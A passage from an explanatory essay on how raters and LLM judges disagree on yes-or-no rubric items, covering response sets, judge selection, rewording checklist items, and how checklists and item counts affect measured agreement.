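The recorded share of "yes" answers is 70% if raters who accept both answers always choose "yes" (f = 1), and 30% if they always choose "no" (f = 0). It can fall anywhere between the two without any rater changing their opinion of the email. An instruction to answer "yes" only when a criterion is fully met could therefore change the result substantially just by telling undecided raters which answer to choose.

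Raters can make errors before they choose between "yes" and "no". Suppose that 10 of the 40 raters who would otherwise report both answers overlook the case for "no" and report only "yes". Then 40 raters report only "yes", 30 report only "no" and 30 report both, so the recorded share of "yes" lies between 40% and 70%.

In this example, if raters make no errors and f is one half, two raters picked at random record opposite answers 50% of the time. In 18% of all pairs (2 × 0.3 × 0.3), one rater accepts only "yes" and the other accepts only "no". In another 32% of all pairs, which is nearly two-thirds of the recorded disagreements, at least one rater also accepts the answer the other gave.

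This can be combined with the threshold model. Suppose thresholds have a spread of 0.15, raters make no errors, and each rater accepts both answers for any email within about 0.08 of their threshold. An email at 0.5 then produces roughly the same 30, 30 and 40. Among the 40 who accept both answers, those who pick at random will often contradict themselves when asked again, which looks like careless reading. Those who always pick "yes" look like people with low thresholds. Neither mistake can be detected from repeated yes-or-no answers, because they don't record whether the rater would also have accepted the other answer.

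Guerdan and colleagues prove that the recorded answers are not enough to recover the response sets, even if nobody makes errors. With f at one half, a 50–50 split could come from the 30, 30 and 40 of the example, from 50 raters who accept only "yes" and 50 who accept only "no", or from 100 raters who all accept both. In the matrix F, the column for "both" is a mixture of the columns for "yes" only and "no" only, so replacing raters who accept both with a mix of the other two kinds can leave the totals unchanged. Recruiting more raters makes the 50% more precise but doesn't help distinguish the three explanations, because they all predict 50%.

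Their first recommendation is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to choose it whenever both answers seem reasonable. Each response set then has its own answer, so no information is lost. The instruction also gives "maybe" a more definite meaning than the 3 on Husain's five-point scale, though some cases will still be borderline, as with any third answer.

Where a third option isn't practical, Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to tick every answer they consider reasonable. The code repository for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* suggests that this could be easier for simple yes-or-no questions, because raters no longer have to struggle to choose one answer. That is plausible, though the same page also includes a call for more research on how much effort the format takes.

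### Choosing the wrong judge model

Evaluators usually decide whether to trust a judge model by comparing its answers with people's answers on a sample. If the people and the judge model choose differently between answers that they both accept, this comparison can favour the wrong judge. Suppose the people in the example always answer "no" when they accept both. Judge A produces exactly the same response sets as they do but picks "yes" in those cases. Judge B never accepts both. The percentages for the judges come from asking each one many times:

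| | "Yes" only | "No" only | Both | Recorded "yes" | Accepts "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| Judge A | 30% | 30% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Judge B | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

On recorded answers, Judge B matches people perfectly and Judge A looks far too lenient. But suppose the company wants to send any email whose tone at least half of its raters could accept as professional. The chatty email passes based on people's response sets, since 70% of people accept "yes". It also passes based on Judge A's response sets, but Judge B would block it. The one-half cut-off applies to the share of raters and is separate from any rater's own threshold. Guerdan and colleagues treat the choice of cut-off as a policy decision for the evaluator.

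They propose comparing judges on how often each answer appears in the response sets. For each answer, they take the difference between the judge's share and people's share, square it, and add up the squares. Judge A scores 0, a perfect match. Judge B scores (0.7 − 0.3)² for "yes" and 0 for "no", or 0.16 in total.

The preprint tests how much this matters with real data from 11 rating tasks, including the toxicity of online comments, the fluency of summaries, and whether one sentence follows from another. It describes asking each judge model about each example ten times, using one instruction to pick a single answer and another to select all reasonable ones. A judge counted as good if it made the same decisions as people about which outputs to block, or gave the same estimate of how many outputs had a property such as toxicity.

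The datasets contained people's single answers but not their response sets, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the sets using a parameter β, the probability that a person who recorded the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. In the example with f at one half, 50 people record "no" and 20 of them accept both, so β is 20/50, or 0.4. They varied β over the range they had measured in the judge models.

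The judges differed widely in how they handled undecided cases. For the fluency of summaries, their own β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. These differences affected which judge ranked best. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers nine commercial models and reports that judges chosen by standard methods performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets. An earlier draft gave 34%, based on five models and toxicity alone. Both figures are worst cases. In one comparison in the code repository, the standard method ranked the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, fourth.

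The damage varied by task. For one of the sentence-inference tasks, choosing by kappa led to the same judge as testing the estimates directly would have. For fluency, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on a measure that compares the spread of recorded answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. This happened even with β for people set to zero, so the judges' own handling of undecided cases was enough to cause it.

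Evaluators who already have a large set of yes-or-no answers don't need to start again. In the experiments, about 100 extra ratings in which people gave both a single answer and a response set were enough to estimate how raters choose. Judges selected using that estimate were almost as good as those selected with complete information. Without these extra ratings, Guerdan and colleagues advise comparing the full distribution of recorded answers instead of the majority answer. Comparing distributions did nearly as well as using response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

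It is less clear which measure of the distance between distributions to use. The preprint's main text favours one direction of KL divergence, a measure whose result depends on which distribution comes first. A figure caption in its appendix favours the opposite direction, and the code repository recommends a related measure, JS divergence.

The study's design may make the problem look larger than it would be in ordinary use. For toxicity, the researchers deliberately sampled comments that people disagreed about, and the effect would be smaller in a test set with more clear cases. For four of the summary tasks, including fluency, eight raters had scored each summary from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 4 and 5 as positive. Because the researchers rather than the raters set this cut-off, some of the gap between people and judges could come from that decision. The judge models are also old,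 so the mechanism matters more than the ranking of particular models.

Nobody measured how often people in these tasks would have accepted both answers, which is the largest gap in the evidence. The experiments show what would happen if people's β were within the range found for the judges, but people could be more or less decisive than that.

### If raters differ in care and in how they choose

The model assumes that raters with the same considered response set are equally likely to make each error, and that raters who report the same set have the same probability of choosing each answer. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, because some raters are more careless than others and some give the benefit of the doubt more readily.

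The equation O = F(Eθ) still describes one group of raters if the matrices contain that group's averages, but it can mislead an evaluator who applies those matrices to another group. Suppose half of the undecided raters in one office always say "yes" and the other half always say "no", so f is 0.5 and the recorded share is 50%. In another office with identical opinions, three-quarters of the undecided raters say "yes", so the share is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.75, or 60%. An analyst who used the first office's f would wrongly conclude that opinions were more favourable in the second office. The extra ratings used to learn how people choose should therefore come from the same kinds of raters as the main data.

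The shortcut of using about 100 extra ratings also assumes that people choose in the same way for every example in a task, which may not be true. Raters who consider both a friendly email and a cold one borderline might still answer "yes" for the friendly one and "no" for the cold one. An average f would then understate how many people accept "yes" for the cold email and overstate it for the friendly one.

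Errors in the response sets can change which judge looks better. According to the code repository, rankings of judges "remain stable" even when people fill in response sets hastily. The proof in the preprint shows only that the ranking is safe if the errors don't push people's answers towards the worse judge. In the example, 70% of people accept "yes", and the rate is 70% for Judge A and 30% for Judge B. If 25 of the 40 people who accept both answers overlook the case for "yes", only 45% will tick it. That is 15 points from Judge B's rate and 25 from Judge A's, so the worse judge appears to be the better match. Guerdan and colleagues found stable rankings in simulations where the differences between judges were unrelated to people's errors. A judge model that overlooks the same things as a hurried reader would not meet that condition.

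## Which items split raters, and does rewording help?

Two raters can agree on the final verdict for almost every output and still disagree about one checklist item on two outputs in five. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*. They held workshops where blind and low-vision people in the UK and residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu discussed which pictures of six familiar objects were fit to show the public. The researchers turned the participants' comments into a checklist for each object, and a picture counts as culturally appropriate only if it meets every item. They left out features that participants strongly disagreed about, such as red tape on a guide cane, so the remaining items should have been fairly uncontroversial.

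### Items that two people read differently

For each object, the researcher who had led the workshops and designed the checklist judged 50 AI-generated pictures, and then a colleague who had not met the participants judged the same pictures. One checklist item for the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, was that it "must not contain heavy embellishment". The two raters agreed on this item for 29 of the 50 pictures (58%). With so few pictures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 71%.

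The designer remembered that the participants accepted decorative patterns woven into the gold border but didn't want extra decoration on the body of the saree. The colleague had only the written item and took it to forbid all embellishment. The designer passed 44 of the 50 pictures. If the colleague's stricter reading explains all 21 splits, the colleague passed only 23, and kappa would be about 0.21.

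The designer's reading of "heavy" depended largely on where the embellishment was, so the disagreement was at least partly about what counts, and not only about how much is too much. Because "heavy" looks like a typical graded word, an evaluator who saw the 58% might try to set a limit on the amount of embellishment. That limit could still have failed a saree with a richly woven border, which the participants would have accepted.

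The two raters agreed on 94% of the final verdicts for the saree, which almost entirely hid the problem. The designer judged that only 12% of the pictures met every item, and a picture that fails on colour fails overall, whatever a rater thinks of its embellishment. For the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat, agreement on the final verdict was 100% because no picture passed, yet Johnson and colleagues found that raters commonly disagreed on whether a boat was "long and narrow". The guide cane had the most passing pictures, 40%, and the lowest agreement on the final verdict, 64%.

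One of the cane's items had a simpler fault. It required the body to "have sections that are a white color", and one rater took the plural to mean at least two sections, while the designer had meant that one was enough. Agreement on this item was 88%, with an interval of about 76% to 94%. The designer passed all 50 canes, and the colleague failed six of them. Johnson and colleagues suggest writing "at least one section", which would make the designer's meaning explicit.

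The right correction is less obvious for an item in *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026), a collection of research proposals by computer science students. Two instructors graded each of 55 draft proposals on 36 items, including one on the availability of a methodology. They were inconsistent on drafts whose methodology was only a very short list, because the item didn't make clear whether a methodology had to be adequate or just present.

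The evaluator can specify either reading by adding a few words to the item. If any list counts, raters will probably agree on nearly every draft, but a student can no longer learn from a "yes" whether the methodology is any good. If the list has to be adequate, the answer is more useful, but the item is still vague because each instructor has to decide what counts as adequate.

Other splits in the same data did not involve borderline cases. Every draft contained the required metadata, and one rater caused all the disagreement on that item by misapplying the check. On an item about using the course template, some raters answered "no" because a student who had used the template had renamed a chapter heading.

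Zyska and colleagues also describe a draft on cancer treatment that stated broad aims but no research question. The item was scored from 0 to 2, and one instructor gave the draft 1 while another gave it 0. Both noticed the omission but differed over how much credit a broad aim deserves, so their disagreement was almost entirely about the threshold. Three language models split even more widely. GPT-5.2 gave the draft 0, Claude Opus 4.6 gave it 1, and Llama 3.3 gave it 2 on the grounds that the question was clearly formulated.

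### Where two judge models differ

Rao and Callison-Burch provide a much larger breakdown, but it compares two judge models with each other, not people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash applied 931 yes-or-no items to reports written by three AI research systems, which gives 2,793 pairs of answers. The models disagreed on 600 of them, or 21.5%. The researchers then used keywords to sort the items by what they required. The intervals in the last column are rough calculations that treat every pair of answers as independent:

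| Type of requirement | Pairs of answers | Splits | Disagreement | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 30 | 11 | 36.7% | 22–54% |
| Critical analysis | 513 | 143 | 27.9% | 24–32% |
| Mention of something | 1,107 | 238 | 21.5% | 19–24% |
| Comparison | 597 | 118 | 19.8% | 17–23% |
| Enumeration | 27 | 4 | 14.8% | 6–32% |
| Depth | 84 | 12 | 14.3% | 8–23% |

The quantitative items have the highest rate, but their 30 pairs of answers come from only ten items, each applied to three reports. Since answers to the same item probably resemble each other, the true uncertainty is likely larger than the intervals show. The interval for quantitative items starts barely above the overall rate of 21.5%, so their high rate could easily be due to chance. The evidence is firmer for the critical analysis items, which cover strengths and limitations, because their interval starts at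 about 24%.

The models split on items about depth less often than average, even though depth seems to be a matter of degree. The keywords may not identify graded qualities very well, and one item can belong to several types. Rao and Callison-Burch treat the breakdown as descriptive and say it doesn't establish that rewriting the items would make judges more reliable.

In 452 of the 600 splits, Gemini answered "yes" and Sonnet answered "no". If two raters differ only in their thresholds and make no errors, all their splits on an item go the same way, because the lenient rater accepts everything that the strict one does. A difference in leniency could therefore explain much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Gemini gave 304 more "yes" answers than Sonnet. If Gemini had changed 304 of its "yes" answers to "no", all in cases where Sonnet had answered "no", 296 splits would remain, or 10.6%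 of the pairs.

The disagreement rate also depended on which system wrote the reports. On the same items, the judging models disagreed on 17.1% of the answers about Grok3 DeepSearch, which scored lowest, and 24.6% of those about Gemini DeepResearch, which scored highest. Weak reports may produce more clear failures, so a team that tests its wording on poor outputs may find problems with it only after the outputs improve.

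A second dataset from Rao and Callison-Burch compares a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, with human graders on a chemistry exam. One item asked whether a student fully explained the relationship between potential energy and ionisation energy, and another asked whether the student partially explained it. On the "partially explains" item, the model agreed with the graders on only 5 of 32 answers. Kappa was −0.385, with an interval from −0.71 to −0.11, so agreement was worse than chance. On another item from the same question, about the charge that an electron feels, kappa was 0.93.

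According to Rao and Callison-Burch, the judge tended to give credit for partial explanations that the graders had rejected. The word "partially" may also have caused disagreement. A full explanation earned about two points and a partial one about one, and the highest total that any student received equals the sum of all the items except the one for a partial explanation. The graders therefore seem to have used "partially" to mean "partially but not fully", but a judge that reads the item by itself could reasonably decide that a full explanation also meets it.

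Adding "but not fully" would fix that, but probably not every split. The graders credited about 42% of all students with a full explanation, so if the 32 answers were typical, about 13 of them were full explanations. That is enough to account for only about half of the 27 splits. The rest would still depend on how much a student must write to get partial credit.

Low agreement doesn't prove that an item is vague. One item for pictures of a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille, required the dots to form valid cells with three or four rows and two columns. That leaves little room for interpretation, but GPT-4o, the judge model that Johnson and colleagues tested, agreed with the designer on only 39% of the pictures. It passed 66% of them, while the designer passed 10%. The model apparently had trouble seeing how the dots were arranged, and rewording the item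 can't do much about that.

### What each rewording does to a borderline case

A fifth invented email helps to show how a reworded item can produce uniform answers to a different question. The condescending email reads: "Dear Ms Okafor, I shall be absent on 14 March. I trust that even you can manage for one day. Kind regards, Daniel Reed." Few managers would call this professional, though its grammar and layout are faultless. The table applies two precise-looking substitutes for "Is the tone professional?" to four of the emails, assuming that raters place the chatty email at 4 on the formality scale and the other three higher:

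| Email | At least 4 out of 7 for formality? | No slang, a greeting and a sign-off? |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | yes | yes |
| Chatty | yes | depends on whether "stuff" is slang |
| Cold | yes | no |
| Condescending | yes | yes |

The two managers who both rated the chatty email 4 for formality used to disagree about whether it was professional. With a shared **numerical cut-off** of 4, both answer "yes". They may not have changed their minds, and the manager who expects a 5 from staff may still dislike the email. The item now measures formality, so the condescending email also passes.

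Ratings have borderline cases too, since a rater may hesitate between 3 and 4. In the threshold model, if thresholds have a spread of 0.12 and reading errors a spread of 0.09, two raters agree about an email at 0.6 with a probability of 62%. If everyone adopts the same cut-off at 0.5, only the reading errors remain, and the probability rises to 77%. For an email exactly at 0.5, it is still 50%. A shared cut-off therefore narrows the band of disputed emails but doesn't eliminate it, and it helps most when differences between thresholds, rather than reading errors, caused the splits.

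A number also has to refer to something the rater can measure. The guide cane had to be shaped like a "long (5-foot) stick", but a picture of a cane on a blank background has no scale, so nobody could check the length exactly. GPT-4o agreed with the designer on 72% of the canes overall, but on only 44% of those the designer had failed.

**Examples and counter-examples.** Listing the formal email as a "yes" and the rude one as a "no" helps little, because nobody disputed those cases. Listing the chatty email as a "no" helps more, because it shows raters how someone else judged a borderline case. But they still have to guess which feature made it a "no". One rater may conclude that smileys are unprofessional, and another that first names are. Given "Hi Ngozi, could I take 14 March off? Thanks, Dan", the first will answer "yes" and the second "no".

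Giving a reason with each example reduces this guesswork. The saree's designer could have shown a decorated border as acceptable and a decorated body as unacceptable, and explained that the difference was the decoration's location. Johnson and colleagues recommend an annotation guide of this kind, with example images and advice on borderline cases. Such a guide would give other raters some of what the designer had learned in the workshops. New cases can still fall between the examples, such as a saree whose border pattern spreads slightly into the body.

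**A rule for doubtful cases.** *InFoBench*, a benchmark of how well language models follow instructions, allows a "yes" only if the text entirely fulfils the requirement. Rules like this against partial credit work for requirements with countable parts, but they give a partly met requirement the same "no" as one that isn't met at all.

For tone, the rule mainly determines which answer undecided raters choose, and agreement about the chatty email may rise considerably. A lenient rule could raise agreement just as much by making the same raters answer "yes", so the increase isn't evidence that the email was unprofessional.

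In Zyska and colleagues' study, instructors who graded during the semester had to resolve uncertainty in favour of the student, because their scores affected real grades. Those who graded the drafts again afterwards had no such instruction, and their scores on an item about how well a proposal presents its problem were on average 0.31 points lower on a scale from 0 to 2. The missing instruction may have contributed to this, but most of the second group were senior staff, who may have been stricter anyway.

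Raters who share a rule for doubtful cases still disagree sometimes, because they differ over which cases are doubtful. A manager who finds the chatty email plainly acceptable has no reason to apply the strict rule and answers "yes", while a more hesitant colleague applies it and answers "no".

**Splitting the item.** "No slang, a greeting and a sign-off" replaces one judgement of tone with three narrower checks. The condescending email passes all three, and the chatty email is still unsettled because raters may disagree about whether "stuff" is slang. The evaluator can catch the condescending email by adding an item that forbids condescension, but condescension is also a matter of degree, which is the problem the split was supposed to remove.

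Splitting one question into several items can also make the combined standard stricter than people's overall judgement. Johnson and colleagues applied their finished checklists to the pictures from the workshops. The results matched the majority's judgement for more than 80% of the pictures, although those pictures had also helped to shape the items. But for five of the six objects, fewer pictures passed the checklist than the majority had accepted. For the saree, 31% of the pictures passed, while the majority had accepted 50%.

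Part of this difference arises because the Indian participants could say that a picture needed improvement, and the researchers counted this as acceptance. The all-must-pass rule also contributes by design, because it fails a picture for a single flaw. People may forgive one flaw in an otherwise good picture, even if they agree that each item describes something important.

### What happened when researchers changed the wording

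Graded examples have produced small gains. In the chemistry data, Rao and Callison-Burch gave Gemini 3 Flash five graded student answers, with a balance of "met" and "unmet" verdicts, before it judged new ones. Its agreement with the human graders rose from 78.0% to 80.7% of 819 decisions. The examples corrected 54 decisions but introduced 32 new errors. A 95% interval for the gain would run from about 0.5 to 4.9 points if the decisions were independent, but each student's answer produced several decisions, so the researchers don't claim statistical significance.

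In a separate run, agreement was 77.2% without examples of graded answers, 80.0% with five and 80.8% with twenty. Most of the benefit seems to come from the first few examples, although differences this small could be due to chance. Adding examples also leaves the text of the item unchanged.

*ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark for AI research agents, tested changes to its checklist items. Adding examples written by people raised macro F1 by about 1 to 4 points, while having a language model expand the items lowered it by about 15 to 20. This may be because a longer item contains more conditions, and a judge may fail an output for missing a condition that whoever wrote the item never intended. The model also has to infer what an item is for, which a person adding an example usually knows.

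In the preregistered study *Agreement Without Alignment*, clarifying items without the help of human labels raised consensus among judge models but did not raise their agreement with people. To see how this can happen, suppose that most people accept the chatty email, as do two of three judge models. A language model then "clarifies" the item by adding that professional emails contain no emoticons. All three judges now answer "no", so they agree with one another but disagree with most people.

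Johnson and colleagues hope that rewording items until people agree more will also make judge models more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* doesn't contradict this, since its clarifications used no human labels, but it suggests that the source of a clarification matters. The workshops had established which kind of embellishment the participants disliked, whereas a model given only the sentence about "heavy embellishment" could have chosen any of several precise readings.

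Another experiment measured what an item can lose when someone makes it too narrow. The researchers behind *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* took expert-written checklists and had a language model introduce one kind of fault at a time. One fault was subjective language. Another was rigidity, which the guide groups with faults that make an item measure the wrong thing. GPT-5.5 then played five experts for each task, who voted on whether each item was essential. The guide converts the votes into a content validity ratio:

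ratio = (number of "essential" votes − N/2) / (N/2)

N is the number of experts. With five experts, the ratio is 1 if all of them call the item essential, 0.2 if three do and −1 if none does, so each vote is worth 0.4. On 15 tasks, the researchers varied the share of items that they corrupted. When they made items rigid, the average ratio fell by 1.35 for each unit of that share, so a rigid item lost more than three of its five votes on average. Two related faults typically caused similar losses, but subjective language did not. It seems the simulated experts could still regard a vaguely worded requirement as essential, but they often rejected a rigid substitute for it.

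The faults were deliberate, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary clarifications go wrong. The experts were also simulated, and real ones might vote differently. The result still points to a risk that doesn't show up in agreement figures, because two raters may apply a rigid item with perfect consistency.

A test reported in the same guide gives a reason for caution about letting a model decide which items need rewording. Claude Opus 4.8 read 540 checklists, 60 of which the researchers had left intact, and had to name the fault in each or report that there was none. It recognised only 18% of the intact checklists as sound. A team that rewrote every item such a reviewer criticised would change many that had nothing wrong with them.

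### Telling a gap in the wording from a borderline case

Some splits do come from gaps in the specification that an evaluator can fix, as *Beyond Black-Box Labels* argues. The six splits over canes with one white section are a good example. The designer had a definite meaning in mind but wrote a sentence that allowed another. It would therefore be a mistake to treat these splits as a sign that whiteness is vague, or to preserve them as a legitimate difference of opinion.

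A simple way to find such gaps is to ask raters what they took the item to mean. Johnson and colleagues had the second rater take notes on uncertain cases and then compare them with the designer's. The notes are most useful if raters write them before hearing each other's reasons, since they may then adjust their own accounts. "I thought it needed two white sections" points to a gap, while "I thought it was slightly too informal" points to a difference in threshold, which rereading the item is unlikely to resolve.

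The evaluator can then ask whether a proposed clarification states what the item meant all along. Someone who had demanded two white sections could accept "at least one" as a correction and withdraw the earlier answer. A manager who expects a 5 for formality has no such reason to accept that "professional" means a 4, so accepting it would be adopting a policy rather than correcting a misreading. The "heavy embellishment" item falls between these cases, because distinguishing the border from the body restores what the participants meant but may leave vague how much decoration they would tolerate on the body.

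Raters should also try the new wording on fresh outputs, including some chosen because they lie close to the new line between yes and no, since an ordinary set may contain few of these. If the old wording had a simple gap, most of the splits should disappear even among the outputs near the line. If the splits reappear there, the rewording has only moved the borderline.

Hardly any item will pass this test perfectly. Even "at least one white section" has borderline cases, such as a cane in pale grey or cream. How much such cases matter depends on how often image generators produce them and how much of the score rests on them.

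If the managers still disagree, having them rate the same emails on a scale more than once can show whether they have different thresholds, rank the emails in different orders or change their own judgments from day to day. A shared cut-off helps only with differences in threshold.

Finally, the evaluator needs answers from the people whose standard the item is supposed to express, on outputs that weren't used in the rewording. Otherwise, raters could agree more because they have all learned the same wrong rule. For the saree, those people are residents of Kerala, and for the email, they are the managers who receive such requests. If the managers agree about formality but the condescending email still passes, the evaluator should call the item "formality", and the checklist still lacks a measure of professionalism.

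## Do checklists of yes-or-no items make raters agree more?

Rewording one item may resolve little disagreement, but evaluators usually replace a broad rating with a list of narrow questions. Several studies report that raters then agree much more. The gain seems real for language models used as judges, but it is harder to attribute to the yes-or-no answers, because evaluators who switch from a rating to a checklist usually make four changes at once: they split the criterion into parts, word each part more specifically, ask more questions and allow only two answers.

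### Twelve judge models, with ratings and with checklists

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of having 12 judge models assess summaries and chatbot replies. In one condition, the judges rated each quality, such as fluency, on a short scale (1 to 5 for summaries, mostly 1 to 3 for replies). In another, they answered a checklist, and the score was the share of "yes" answers. People wrote a few starting questions for each quality, and GPT-4o added variations and removed unsuitable ones. For fluency, four starting questions became 35 items. For instance, a question about whether all words are spelled correctly led to another about the spelling of proper nouns. The checklists for the four summary qualities had 113 items in total.

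The table shows kappa between judge models of similar size:

| Judge models | Summaries, rating | Summaries, checklist | Replies, rating | Replies, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Three large | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Three medium | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Three small | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Three GPT models | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

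The checklist had a large effect on summaries and a much smaller one on replies, where the small judges gained almost nothing. Large judges that explained each rating before giving it reached 0.61 on replies, close to the checklist's 0.67. The checklist scores also matched people's ratings of the summaries somewhat better than the plain ratings did, with an average correlation across the judges of 0.48 rather than 0.40. Most of that improvement came from judges that had done badly with ratings. GPT-4o rose from 0.32 to 0.50, while Mistral-Large, the best judge, rose only from 0.52 to 0.55.

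Lee and colleagues report an average gain in agreement of 0.45, which is more than the table suggests. Their figure seems to be based on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. For complete yes-or-no data, alpha should nearly equal the version of kappa used here, and it does for the checklist. But the two differ widely for the ratings, even after conversion to yes or no (for summaries, alpha is 0.11 and kappa is 0.28). The reason is unclear, so the smaller gain in kappa is the safer figure.

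The version of kappa in the table favors the checklist because it counts a 3 and a 4 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 and a 5, which gives judges many more ways to disagree on a five-point scale. Lee and colleagues checked for this by merging the five-point ratings into "yes" and "no" after the judges had given them. For all 12 judges, this raised kappa on summaries from 0.19 to 0.28, still far below the checklist's 0.48. Lee and colleagues conclude that the checklist's advantage is not solely a matter of output format, which is convincing for the full group. For the three large judges, however, the same merging raised kappa from 0.16 to about 0.46, closing nearly three-fifths of the gap. Much of the apparent gain among the most capable judges may therefore come from near misses that were counted as full disagreements.

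A checklist can also raise kappa by mixing items that nearly always get a "yes" with items that nearly always get a "no". Suppose two raters check emails for correct spelling and for an apology. Each answers "yes" to the first item for 90% of emails and to the second for 10%, choosing those emails at random. On each item they agree 82% of the time, as chance predicts, so kappa is 0. But if an analyst pools the two items, half of all answers are "yes", so chance agreement is calculated as 50%. Kappa is then (0.82 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.64, although the raters agree only by chance on which emails are better. Lee and colleagues report one kappa for each quality and none for single items, so some of their gain could come from pooling.

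Their example of a chat reply shows how easy many items are to pass. The reply is a bland remark that something "was really cool", and the judge answered "yes" to seven of eight items on its naturalness. These included whether the tone was consistent, whether the reply avoided jargon and whether it was free of major grammatical errors. A one-sentence reply is unlikely to fail such checks, and two judges could agree on nearly all of them while disagreeing about whether anyone would talk like that.

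Three people also applied the relevance checklist to 100 summaries. Their kappa was 0.53, while the three large judge models reached 0.88 on the same quality. Lee and colleagues cite a value of about 0.7 for the people who originally rated the dataset. Those ratings came from different people and covered more than relevance, so the comparison doesn't show whether checklists make people agree more or less.

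Better evidence about human raters comes from health care. In *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models*, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) tested Adaptive Precise Boolean rubrics, a method from Google, on answers about metabolic health. The method splits broad ratings into many narrow yes-or-no questions and keeps only those relevant to the case. They report higher agreement than with Likert scales (ordered ratings such as 1 to 5), among both experts and non-experts, in about half the time. The time saved depends partly on leaving questions out, and the higher agreement could come from the narrower questions as easily as from having only two answers to choose from.

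### How a total can be steady when its items are not

Asking more questions can raise agreement on the total score even if raters still split on every question, because a rater's errors on different questions partly cancel out. Psychologists call a measure reliable to the extent that differences in its scores reflect real differences between the things measured. Reliability runs from 0 to 1, and for two raters whose errors are unrelated, it equals the correlation between their scores.

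The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability R of a total of k items, each with reliability r:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The total of ten items with a reliability of 0.3 each has a reliability of 3/3.7, or 0.81. If the scores on each item have a variance of 1, then 0.3 of that reflects the real quality of the email and 0.7 is error. The real part is the same in all ten items, so adding them multiplies it by ten and its variance by a hundred, which gives 30. The errors are unrelated, so their variances add up to 7. The real part therefore makes up 30/37 of the variance of the total.

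If half of all answers are "yes", two raters whose answers to an item correlate at 0.3 give the same answer for only 65% of emails. They disagree on three or four of the ten items for a typical email, but their totals correlate at 0.81. Someone who saw only the totals would probably conclude that the items were clear.

The formula also applies to graded answers. Ratings from 1 to 5 on ten narrow questions would gain reliability in the same way, so a fair test of the yes-or-no format has to compare it with graded ratings on the same number of items.

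The formula assumes that the items are parallel, meaning that they all measure the same thing equally well and that their errors are unrelated. Real checklists break this assumption. A manager who cares mostly about polish may be too harsh on the chatty email's greeting, vocabulary and sign-off, all for the same reason. Suppose 0.2 of the error variance of 0.7 comes from such a preference, which affects every item. As items are added, the variance from this preference grows as fast as the variance from real quality, so the ten-item total has a reliability of 30 / (30 + 20 + 5), or 0.55. No number of items could raise it above 0.6. Adding items therefore reduces disagreement from slips of attention much more than disagreement from raters' different ideas of what counts.

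A small experiment by Lee and colleagues is consistent with this. They had Mistral-Large give its broad ratings of chat replies three times, with some randomness in its output, and averaged the results. The correlation with people's ratings stayed at 0.64. Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that a judge makes every time.

Correlating totals can also hide differences in raters' thresholds. Suppose a strict judge always answers "no" to one item that a lenient judge always passes, and they agree on everything else. Their totals differ by one on every email, but the correlation is 1 because both judges put the emails in the same order. A correlation between totals is therefore good evidence of how similarly raters rank the emails, but very little evidence of where each rater puts the cut-off.

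### A large gain with three answers

A checklist can greatly increase agreement even when its answers aren't binary. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) is a benchmark of unsolved biomedical research questions, which have no answer key. At first, judge models scored the answers on a continuous scale for a few abstract dimensions. Jeong then had a strong model write five to eight checklist items for each question and kept them fixed for all judges. The judges marked each item as met (1), partial (0.5) or not met (0).

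Agreement between judge models, measured by Spearman correlation, rose from 0.35 to 0.82. The correlation measures how similarly two judges rank the answers, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Jeong calculated it from each answer's total, so it doesn't measure how often the judges marked an item differently.

The items were much more specific than the dimensions they replaced. One question was whether treatments aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system could slow Alzheimer's disease. One item for it required the answer to acknowledge that no such treatment had entered clinical trials for the disease. Jeong required every item to be "binary-checkable" and ruled out wording such as "Discusses the mechanism well". The judges could still answer "partial", but the items were designed so that they would rarely need to.

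Jeong credits the improvement to fixing the checklist in advance, because all judges then apply the same criteria. Much of the improvement could also come from the number of items. If each new item were only as reliable as the old score, the Spearman–Brown formula would predict a rise from 0.35 to 0.73 with five items and to 0.81 with eight. The comparison is rough because the formula isn't meant for rank correlations and the old method already used more than one dimension. Still, a gain of this size could occur without any single item being especially clear.

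We can't conclude that the middle answer caused the improvement, because Jeong did not have judges mark the same items with only two answers, as tests like *ResearchRubrics* do to isolate the format. *CheckEval* contains a hint that a middle answer can matter. For poor chat replies, Lee and colleagues found that strict yes-or-no answers about groundedness (whether a reply uses the facts supplied) often led to uniformly low scores, while ratings better separated bad replies from very bad ones. Judges who all give such replies close to 0 agree almost perfectly, but only because the format keeps them from recording differences they might have disagreed about.

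Jeong left the comparison with human experts for later work, so 0.82 describes only how well the models agree with each other. Models can agree with each other more than they agree with people. Elsewhere in the same study, two judge models decided whether cited papers supported the claims attached to them, with a kappa of about 0.76. When people without expert training did a preliminary check of such decisions, their agreement with the models was only 0.29 and 0.51. However, that task didn't use the checklists, and the people may have been wrong rather than the models.

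### When one broad rating does as well

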